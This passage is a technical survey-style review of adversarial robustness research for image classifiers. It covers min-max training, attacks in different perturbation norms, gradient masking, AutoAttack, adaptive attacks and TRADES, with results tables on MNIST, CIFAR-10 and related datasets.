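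DDN was in the pool for L2 attacks, but the algorithm did not select it at any of the three sizes. Newer attacks contributed more for the same number of queries. One of the selected attacks uses a rule similar to DDN's, shrinking the search radius after a success and enlarging it after a failure.

Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations with AutoAttack, which tests one budget at a time. At the standard L2 budget, the 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 new networks, and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. Under L∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. On an L∞ min-max-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's laboratory, the new attacks lowered L2 accuracy from 59.3% to 58.6%, but left L∞ accuracy at 51.5%, compared with 51.0% under AutoAttack. A test designed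 for a single L∞ budget is still slightly better for supporting claims about that budget.

The main advantage is that one run gives the whole curve. A comparison of two defences can also stop early, because extra queries can only lower a network's curve. If an older defence has had the full 12,000 queries and a new one scores below it at every perturbation budget after only 4,000, further testing cannot reverse the order.

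Scionis and colleagues also rank defences by area. They divide the area under a network's curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary defence which, for each image, is as robust as the best network in the set. This avoids choosing a budget, but the score depends on which other networks are in the set. The score also averages over all budgets, so a network that is strong against small changes can get the same score as one that is strong only against large changes.

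Every attack in the pool follows the target network's own gradients, so a network with masked gradients could weaken all of them. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such defences accurately, and suggest adding attacks that don't use gradients.

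## Perturbations outside the trained set, 2017 to 2026

Min-max training lowers the loss on changes within one perturbation set. Its guarantee does not cover changes outside that set, which an attacker is free to use. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against L∞ perturbations, which limit the change to each pixel, so the obvious tests are large changes to a few pixels, rotations, and combinations of the two. Their MNIST network had looked close to secure under L∞ attacks, but much of its robustness came from a shortcut.

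### What the MNIST network had learned

When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their MNIST network, they found that only three of its 32 filters did anything, and that each of these three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter cannot detect an edge or a stroke. It rescales each pixel, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero:

output = max(0, αx − β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the output is zero for every pixel below half brightness. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can brighten a blank pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, so the output stays at zero and the change doesn't reach the later layers. A second network, trained from a different random start, learned the same kind of filter.

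"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" showed that an ordinarily trained network can get similar protection without any adversarial training if every input pixel is rounded to 0 or 1. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels already have one of these two values, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of up to 0.3 can push only that 6% across the midpoint, which is about 47 of the 784 pixels. Under a white-box iterated attack, the rounded network's error rate was at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% of the min-max-trained network under its strongest PGD test. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can weaken an iterated attack, so the 11.4% may be too low, but the limit of about 47 pixels doesn't depend on the attack used.

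Mądry and colleagues had also tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, but PGD fooled that network on every test image. Its thresholds erase changes to dark pixels but still pass on the exact brightness of inked ones, which may be why it failed even though full rounding worked.

Both tricks depend on the L∞ limit. A threshold removes most of the change when an attacker shifts all 784 pixels by 0.3, a total of 235, but none of it when an attacker turns ten blank pixels white, a total of only 10. Rounding can even help an attacker who changes few pixels, because a change of just over half the brightness range is then enough to make a pixel count as full ink.

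### The elastic-net attack

Mądry's laboratory invited outsiders to attack the MNIST network under the rule that no pixel may change by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the rule. They used the elastic-net attack, which minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f is the same term as in C&W, and setting β to 0 gives C&W's L2 attack. A squared penalty is almost zero for a very faint change, so C&W can spread faint noise over many pixels. The L1 penalty grows in direct proportion to the size of the change. Faint changes that contribute little then add more to the penalty than they help the attack, so the attack concentrates on fewer pixels.

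Sharma and Chen computed their adversarial examples on three undefended networks at once and transferred them to the min-max-trained network, so the attack never used the target's gradients. The table shows results on 1,000 test digits for attacks that aimed for any wrong label. The parameter κ sets how confidently the source networks must misclassify an example. The perturbation sizes are averages over the successful examples.

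| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Elastic net, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Elastic net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| C&W, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| C&W, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

At κ = 30, the elastic-net attack succeeded 94.5% of the time with an average L1 change of 34. Given the L2 figure, this is roughly equivalent to changing 67 pixels by half the brightness range. PGD succeeded 99.9% of the time but needed an L1 change of 270, about eight times as much. PGD is a weak comparison because it had a budget of 0.8, and any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn the whole picture grey. C&W, a better comparison, succeeded 99.1% of the time without an L1 penalty, so most of the elastic-net attack's success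 came from removing the limit on single pixels, and the penalty mainly made the changes sparser.

The attack did not contradict the claim by Mądry and colleagues, which covered only changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. In the successful elastic-net examples at κ = 30, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.97. Sharma and Chen call the 0.3 limit unrealistic. They argue that their examples look less altered than PGD's, which have visible noise over the whole image even at 0.3. They support this with sample pictures but did not test it on human viewers.

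Raising the L∞ budget in training does not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. It trained well up to 0.3, but from 0.4 upwards its accuracy was 10% or 11% on both unaltered and attacked digits, about what a network scores by giving every digit the same label. They tried only one network design, so a larger one might have coped with 0.4, but no design can cope with a budget above 0.5.

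### Rotated digits and flipped pixels

Rotation is an even simpler way to leave the L∞ set. Turning a digit by 20 degrees changes many pixels by much more than 0.3 but leaves it readable. The ensemble-training team rotated MNIST digits by this angle and then ran an iterated L∞ attack on them. The min-max-trained network and the team's own rounding network each misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits before the attack, but both fell to 65% accuracy under it. When the team also flipped five randomly chosen pixels in each image, accuracy dropped below 50%.

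The team noted that neither network had trained on rotated digits and that a defender could add them to the training data. They left open whether anyone can list every type of change an attacker might use.

### Robustness that gradient attacks overstated

Mądry and colleagues tested their L∞-trained networks with an L2 version of PGD, and the MNIST network still had good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5. Changes that large can confuse people too, so the result suggested that L∞ training protects against perturbations well outside the set used in training. Later attacks contradicted this. Rony and colleagues found that an L2 change of about 1.8 or less was enough to make the network misclassify half the test digits.

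The threshold filters offer an explanation. When a blank pixel is below the threshold, a slight change to it leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for that pixel is also zero. A gradient attack in the L2 norm then does not change the pixel, although turning it fully white would add ink to the digit. An attack that tries changes and checks the network's outputs can still find this change.

Tramèr and Boneh, two members of the ensemble-training team, confirmed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that L∞ training on MNIST masks gradients for attacks in other norms. They then trained a network on gradient-based L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. It resisted the L∞ attacks but only appeared to resist the L1 and L2 ones, and its accuracy was 52% under attacks that need no gradients. Gradient masking thus occurred on MNIST even with L1 and L2 attacks in the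 training, although researchers had thought that training on strong iterated attacks rules it out.

Schott and colleagues had argued more broadly in 2018 that the min-max-trained network overfits the L∞ metric. In their tests it was highly vulnerable to L2 changes and to L0 changes, which alter a limited number of pixels by any amount. They proposed a classifier called analysis by synthesis, which judges a digit by how well several generative models can reproduce it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* points out that this did not remove the conflict between norms, because one version resists L0 and L2 attacks but not L∞ attacks, while another resists L0 and L∞ attacks but not L2 attacks.

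### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their example, each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature, x₀, equals y with high probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but their sum averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label almost 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature to the other class's average. This flips the sign of the sum's average, but the attacker can change x₀ by only 0.04. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 into −1, but can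 change the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the L∞ attack and fails under the L1 attack, while one that relies on the sum does the opposite.

No other way of combining the features helps. The L∞ attacker can lower every weak feature of an input with label +1 by 0.04, and the L1 attacker can reverse x₀ in an input with label −1. In both cases x₀ is then +1 with probability p₀ and every weak feature averages −0.02, so the two kinds of attacked input have the same distribution. A classifier therefore outputs +1 equally often in both cases, and its two error rates add up to 1. The same holds with the labels swapped. The average error under the two attacks is therefore at least ½, which is no better than ignoring the input.

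Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. They arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker move x₀ to any of N positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, for example, give N = 49. The average error is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

On real images, robustness to one type of change conflicts with robustness to another, but the two are far from mutually exclusive. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is far simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. People can read digits under both kinds of change, so some classifier must be able to resist both. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a network trained against several types of change usually had an error rate 5 to 10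 percentage points higher than networks trained against each type alone.

### Two objectives for several perturbation sets

To train against several perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ, a defender first has to decide what to minimise. Tramèr and Boneh compare two objectives:

- the average loss, E[ (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ];
- the worst-case loss, E[ max over δ in any of the Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

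To minimize the average loss over n perturbation sets, the defender runs one attack per set and trains on all the resulting images. Minimizing the worst-case loss uses the same attacks, but the defender trains only on the image with the highest loss. Both methods take about n times as much computation as training against one set.

Union accuracy is the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack tested. It is the relevant figure for security because an attacker can choose among attacks, and it can never exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single attack. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly under an L∞ attack and 60% under an L1 attack, its average accuracy is 60%. Its union accuracy is also 60% if both attacks succeed on the same images, but only 20% if they succeed on entirely different ones.

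Ordinary PGD is inefficient for L1 attacks because the steepest L1 step puts the whole change into the single pixel value with the largest gradient entry, so the attack needs many steps to alter a useful number of values. SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's version of PGD, spreads each step equally over all pixel values whose gradient entries are above a chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile, each step on a CIFAR-10 image would change about 31 of the 3,072 values.

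Maini, Wong and Kolter aimed only at the worst-case loss. They argued that separate attacks approximate it badly, since each attack searches its own set and ignores the room that the others offer. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, combines the norms within a single attack:

1. Start from no change. Take one steepest step for each norm, giving three candidates.
2. Move each candidate back into its own perturbation set if it has left it.
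3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The attack can begin with faint noise over the whole image, switch to large changes in a few pixels and switch back, depending on which raises the loss most. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1, a network trained this way had a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, it had 47.0%, compared with 40.6%. The gain was larger on MNIST, but 58.4% is still well below the roughly 89% of digits that min-max training against L∞ alone had seemed to protect.

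### What single-norm and joint training give in 2026

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks against different norms, mainly to compare optimisers. Their results also show how much robustness carries over from one norm to another. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for an 18-layer ResNet with the standard optimiser.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
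|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| L2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| L1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| L∞ and L1 | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

L∞ training protects CIFAR-10 networks well against L2 changes of 0.5, which leave undefended networks with almost no accuracy. It protects very poorly against L1 changes. An attacker who can concentrate a total change of 12 on a few values reduces accuracy to 8.1%, even though the L∞ limit allows a total change of up to 96.

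Joint training largely closes this gap. It lowers L∞ accuracy by 5 points compared with L∞ training, and L1 accuracy by less than a point compared with L1 training. Accuracy on unaltered images is no lower than with L∞ training. Yan and colleagues chose which version of each network to report by its L∞ accuracy. This may slightly disadvantage the networks trained against other norms, but a gap of more than 40 points in L1 accuracy is far too large to result from that choice.

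Joint training against several norms need not take longer than L∞ training. Yan and colleagues followed a 2022 method by Croce and Hein, picking one norm at random for each batch instead of attacking every image in all norms. On their largest convolutional network, both kinds of training took about 52 hours.

The failure under L1 attacks also depends on the type of network. Yan and colleagues tested vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. A mid-sized transformer trained only against L∞ attacks kept 31.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 32.6% under L1 attacks. Its union accuracy was 28.1%, and joint training raised it only to 29.6%. The transformers were less accurate overall, however, with just 65% on unaltered images after L∞ training. The result needs checking with longer attacks and with attacks that use no gradients, because Yan and colleagues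 list a ten-step attack as their default, and gradient-based L1 attacks had made models look more robust than they were on MNIST.

During joint training, a model can lose one kind of robustness while keeping the others. In a very wide convolutional network trained with the newer optimiser Muon, L1 accuracy fell from 47.7% at the best point in training to 11.1% at the end. L∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, so a defender monitoring it alone would have missed the L1 drop.

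### Union accuracies and their budgets

Newer methods try to reduce the conflict between norms. Jiang and Singh's 2024 method makes a network's outputs more similar under attacks in different norms. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that reduces the correlation between the network's weights. They used AutoAttack to compare four methods on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, both with an L1 budget of 12.

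| Method | Union, L∞ 2/255 and L2 0.5 | Union, L∞ 8/255 and L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| Jiang and Singh | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| Jiang and Singh, with the added penalty | 59.9% | 37.5% |

Progress since 2019 looks modest in this comparison. The best method of 2026 is 3.5 points ahead of Tramèr and Boneh's at the smaller budgets and less than 2 points ahead at the larger ones.

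The budgets affect the results more than the methods do. At the smaller budgets, union accuracy equals L1 accuracy for all four methods. Every image that survived the L1 attack also survived the others, so the test in effect measured only L1 robustness. At the larger budgets, the L2 attack accounted for nearly all the failures. The best network had 43.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 52.6% under L1 attacks, but only 37.6% under L2 attacks. A union figure therefore means very little without its budgets, and two papers' figures are comparable only if all three budgets match.

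Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, reason that one set of weights may not work equally well against all norms. They train one network against L1 changes and another against L∞ changes, then find a curve of weights connecting the two along which the loss stays low. Networks near either end of the curve do best against the type of change that end was trained on, and those in between do better against L2 changes. Zhang and Wang use layers from several points on the curve as "experts", and a small component called a router picks one expert per layer for each input.

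The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 use budgets of 8/255 (L∞), 0.5 (L2) and 12 (L1). For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding budgets are 4/255, 2.0 and 75.

| Dataset and method | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, multi steepest descent | 54.7% | 17.6% | 33.2% | 24.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, experts | 58.3% | 19.7% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 18.2% |
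| ImageNet-100, multi steepest descent | 69.9% | 38.2% | 49.8% | 62.1% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, experts | 73.6% | 42.0% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 39.7% |

The router gives attackers a target that the older method, multi steepest descent, doesn't have. Zhang and Wang designed an L∞ attack that steers an image towards the expert specialised in L1 changes and makes that expert fail. Accuracy under this attack was 14.6% on CIFAR-100, well below the 19.7% under AutoAttack, and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. If these figures are for the whole network and use the same budgets, its union accuracy can be no higher. The method would then have no demonstrated advantage over multi steepest descent on CIFAR-100, though it would still be ahead on ImageNet-100.

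In Zhang and Wang's tests, allowing more specialised experts raised L∞ accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 42.0% to 47.5% under AutoAttack, but lowered it from 38.2% to 15.7% under the targeted attack. They kept the stricter setting despite its lower score on AutoAttack, the standard test.

### Attacks left out of training

Adding norms to the training helps only against attacks the defender anticipated. Kang and colleagues began studying this problem in 2019 by measuring how robustness carries over between networks trained against different types of change. Their work grew into a benchmark of unforeseen attacks, which use types of change the defender has not trained on.

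Yan and colleagues' joint training never used L2 attacks, so it provides a small test of robustness outside the trained set. The network kept 64.9% accuracy under L2 changes of 0.5, almost as much as the 65.5% of the network trained on L2 changes. A theorem by Tramèr and Boneh helps to explain why. They proved that if a linear classifier withstands attacks in two norms separately, it also withstands every attack that divides its budget between them, for instance by using half of the L∞ budget and half of the L1 budget on the same image.

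These mixtures cover much of the L2 set, because an L2 change can be split into a few large entries, which fit the L1 budget, and many small ones, which fit the L∞ budget. With budgets ε₁ and ε∞, the mixtures include every L2 change up to √(ε₁ · ε∞). For ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this limit is √(12 × 0.0314) ≈ 0.61, so the mixtures cover an L2 budget of 0.5 but not one of 1.5. At 1.5, Croce and Hein's method, which also trains on L∞ and L1 attacks, had the lowest union accuracy of the four methods that Jin and colleagues compared. Tramèr and Boneh found that their CIFAR-10 networks, although not linear, withstood mixtures of norms about as well as the norms taken separately.

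Rotations do not fit this pattern. Tramèr and Boneh proved that combining L∞ noise with a rotation or shift can be strictly stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier, and found the same in experiments on real images. In the ensemble-training team's earlier tests on digits, rotation alone caused an error rate below 5%, but rotation followed by an L∞ attack raised it to 35%. A network that withstands each type of change alone can therefore still fail when an attacker combines two of them.

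Perceptual adversarial training, from Laidlaw and colleagues, aims to cover many types of image change at once without listing them, on the basis that they all leave the picture looking similar. It replaces the norm with a learned distance, which compares two images by the activity they cause inside a neural network, and trains on damaging changes within a budget of that distance. Its protection is limited by how closely this distance, itself the product of a neural network, matches human judgement.

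### A first step or a fit to one metric?

Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined classes of attack "an important stepping stone" towards fully resistant networks. They did not claim that L∞ captures everything that looks alike to a person, and they named better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research. A defender needs a precisely defined set of perturbations to train and test against, and min-max training works with any set that an attack can search. Maini, Wong and Kolter also saw their own method as one step towards universal robustness.

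Schott and colleagues, and Sharma and Chen, drew a different conclusion from the MNIST network. If training can satisfy the L∞ limit with a threshold, the network has adapted to the metric without learning to recognise digits more as people do, and a high score may bring a defender no closer to the real goal. Tramèr and Boneh added that the threshold that makes L∞ robustness easy on MNIST becomes an obstacle when training includes other norms, because it hides the gradients for those norms.

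The two sides disagree mainly about whether L∞ training helps a network resist other kinds of change, and the answer differs by dataset. On MNIST the critics are largely right that it does not. CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole brightness range, so thresholding cannot protect a network there as it does on MNIST, yet L∞ training still produced substantial L2 robustness. It failed almost completely against L1 changes, which is a serious gap, but the same training procedure mostly closed it once someone had defined the L1 set. Rotations, combined changes and attacks that nobody has yet described are harder to reconcile with the view that L∞ training is a first step, because the procedure cannot train on a set until someone defines it.

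## Stronger tests within the trained budget, and what min-max training reaches now

Min-max training is designed to resist only changes within its perturbation set. A better attack inside that set is a more serious threat than one outside it, because the training relies on PGD coming close to the worst allowed change. Since 2018, researchers have tested that assumption with much stronger attacks, and they have tested dozens of rival defences in the same way.

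### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that comes from the defence's design. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the original papers. The study left out ensemble adversarial training because its designers claimed security only against attackers who cannot inspect the network.

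Athalye and colleagues' general technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces a useless gradient with a usable approximation. Many of the defences pass the image through a cleaning function g, such as rounding or compression, before the classifier f, and g has no useful derivative. But g has to return an image close to its input, or the classifier would no longer recognise it. The attacker can run the image through the full defence, f(g(x)), and then compute the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still finds an adversarial example over many steps.

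Against randomised defences, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences run a long optimisation on each input, which makes gradients vanish or explode. Against these, the attackers wrote the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the optimisation does not change, and searched over z.

Random resizing and padding, the idea behind the second-placed entry in the NIPS 2017 competition, was one of the defences that were broken. Its designers had attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left an Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy, and considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over random patterns reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031.

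Adding such a component to min-max training could even make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A network that combined it with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for min-max training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned from weak adversarial examples.

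The two defences that withstood the study were both forms of adversarial training. One was min-max training, and the other was cascade adversarial training, which kept only about 15% accuracy at half the budget. Min-max training adds nothing to the network that blocks gradients, and Mądry and colleagues had already tested it with strong iterated attacks. Their results also showed none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues associate with obfuscated gradients:

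- one-step attacks do better than iterated ones;
- transferred attacks do better than white-box ones;
- attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Researchers later began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Experts tried to break min-max training and could not, which is better evidence for it than the absence of these signs.

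### AutoAttack, component by component

Experts need time to attack each new defence, and researchers who test their own defences often choose poor attack settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

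Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the perturbation set, then uses smaller steps to refine the best result. The step size can change only at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far.

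One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

DLR = − ( Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Here Zᵧ is the true class's logit, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest logits are 8, 6 and 4, and the true class has the largest, the DLR is −(8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = −0.5. It stays at −0.5 if a defence multiplies all logits by 100, so it avoids the rounding problem that let defensive distillation block attacks on cross-entropy. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of the loss against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes.

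The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a chosen wrong class, again with nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can reveal weaknesses in a network whose gradients are misleading for the other three. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that raise the loss, and stops after 5,000 queries.

### What it did to published results

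Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them and 0.03 points higher for the other. It was more than 10 points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in eight.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. TRADES, explained below, is a variant of min-max training. Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training compute their training examples in a single step. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

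| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max training, released network | 47.0% | 44.0% | 3.0 |
| One-step training with a random start | 46.1% | 43.2% | 2.9 |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | 3.4 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% | 33.9 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% | 40.0 |

Mądry and colleagues' paper reported 45.8% under 20-step PGD, only 1.8 points above the AutoAttack result, though Croce and Hein list the published figure as 47.0%. The released network apparently differs slightly from the one in the paper, since it scores 87.1% on unaltered images rather than 87.3%. By either published figure, PGD had come close to AutoAttack's result for this network. By contrast, bilateral adversarial training had looked about 20 points more robust than min-max training but turned out to be 17 points less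 robust.

The result also supports Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, at least on their CIFAR-10 network. On their MNIST network, Square Attack was the most effective of the four attacks, reducing accuracy to 88.6%, while both versions of APGD reduced it to 90.6%. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, and it probably did better because the network's threshold filters hide some gradients.

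No single attack could have replaced the full set. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss but fell to 0.0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB caused no additional errors, while Square Attack alone reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

### Defences that pass a fixed test

A fixed set of attacks is quick to run and gives results that are comparable across papers, but a defence can withstand it without being robust. An adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence, is harder to withstand. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry (2020), examined 13 recent defences and reduced the accuracy of all 13 well below the published figures. Nearly all of the original papers had included some adaptive attack, so the problem was the design of those attacks.

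The original evaluations often reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without accounting for how the new defence differed. Others maximised a loss whose highest value did not correspond to an error, so even a perfect search could fail. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Most were close to ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, aimed at the one or two most important parts of the defence. But no single attack worked on all 13 defences, and the study concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

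Some of the 13 papers claimed that adding their defence to adversarial training increased robustness. In many of these cases, the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, for the same reason as with thermometer encoding.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, showed how wrong even AutoAttack can be. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained, frozen classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with an extremely low learning rate. The denoiser hardly changed the images and contained only ordinary, differentiable layers. Yet adding it raised the accuracy of an undefended 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD from 0% to 88%. Square Attack still reduced the combined network's accuracy to 1%, a clear sign of gradient masking.

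To stop Square Attack as well, Boytsov and colleagues built three such networks, each with a denoiser in front of a classifier, and picked one at random for every query. Square Attack is a random search that checks whether each change raised the loss, so it becomes unreliable when the loss also varies with the choice of network. With classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255, this randomised ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under an extended AutoAttack at 8/255, far above the record for genuine robustness. They then computed adversarial examples on the classifiers alone, without the denoisers, and reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. Their best ensembles without adversarially trained classifiers fell further, from 74% to 5% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 0% on ImageNet.

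AutoAttack was effective against some randomised ensembles. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different adversarially trained designs without the denoiser, the ensemble scored slightly lower under AutoAttack than the three networks' average under PGD, as expected if the attack works properly. An AutoAttack score is therefore fairly reliable for a single network with ordinary min-max training, but much less reliable for a network with unusual components or random behaviour.

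### A different loss and an earlier stop

The 44.0% of 2017 was a starting point for min-max training, and the method has improved a good deal since. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates two goals that the original method combines. It minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. This term penalises the network when an allowed change to the image alters its output, whether or not the output was right. A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy on unaltered images.

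The idea is based on the fact that a network's robust error is its error on unaltered images plus the share of images that it classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the budget. By Croce and Hein's figures, these two parts were 12.9% and 43.1% for the released network of Mądry and colleagues, and 15.1% and 31.8% for the TRADES network. The TRADES network was about two points less accurate on unaltered images, but its share of correctly classified images that were vulnerable to attack was 11 points lower.

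Much of this gain did not require a new loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that min-max training suffers from robust overfitting on several datasets, and that ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best point, matched nearly all the later algorithms, including TRADES. Under AutoAttack, their early-stopped network scored 53.4% and the TRADES network 53.1%. The early-stopped network had twice as many channels per layer, which slightly favours it, but the comparison shows little sign of a large advantage for the TRADES loss.

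Robust overfitting still occurs. In the 2026 experiments by Yan and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.8% at the best point in training to 41.7% at the end, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 78.6% to 82.4%. With the newer optimiser Muon, robust accuracy hardly fell (43.9% to 43.7%), and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 78.0% to 85.7%. A defender who values both kinds of accuracy might well prefer the final Muon network to the best of the others.

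In their survey of related work, Jin and colleagues describe another approach that disturbs the network's weights as well as the image. At each step, it finds a damaging change to the weights and trains the network to keep its loss low despite that change.

Fitting the training data closely is not always harmful in theory. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a small transformer whose inputs contain one informative patch and several patches of noise. They proved that adversarial training can bring the training loss close to zero and still keep the robust error on new data below

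exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

Here C is a constant, d is the number of values per patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the budget, and ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal. The bound is useful when the signal is strong and the budget is small, and it becomes uninformative as τ approaches ‖μ‖. At moderately large budgets, the transformer's attention barely learns and the network behaves like a linear model. Among other conditions, the theorem requires far more dimensions than training images, so it does not contradict the overfitting that Yan and colleagues observed.

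### More data, real and generated

More training images should help a network that overfits. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using an ordinary classifier to label the new ones. Their network scored 89.7% on unaltered images and 59.5% under AutoAttack, six points more than early stopping or TRADES had achieved under that attack. Pre-training on a separate dataset helped less, giving 54.9% under AutoAttack.

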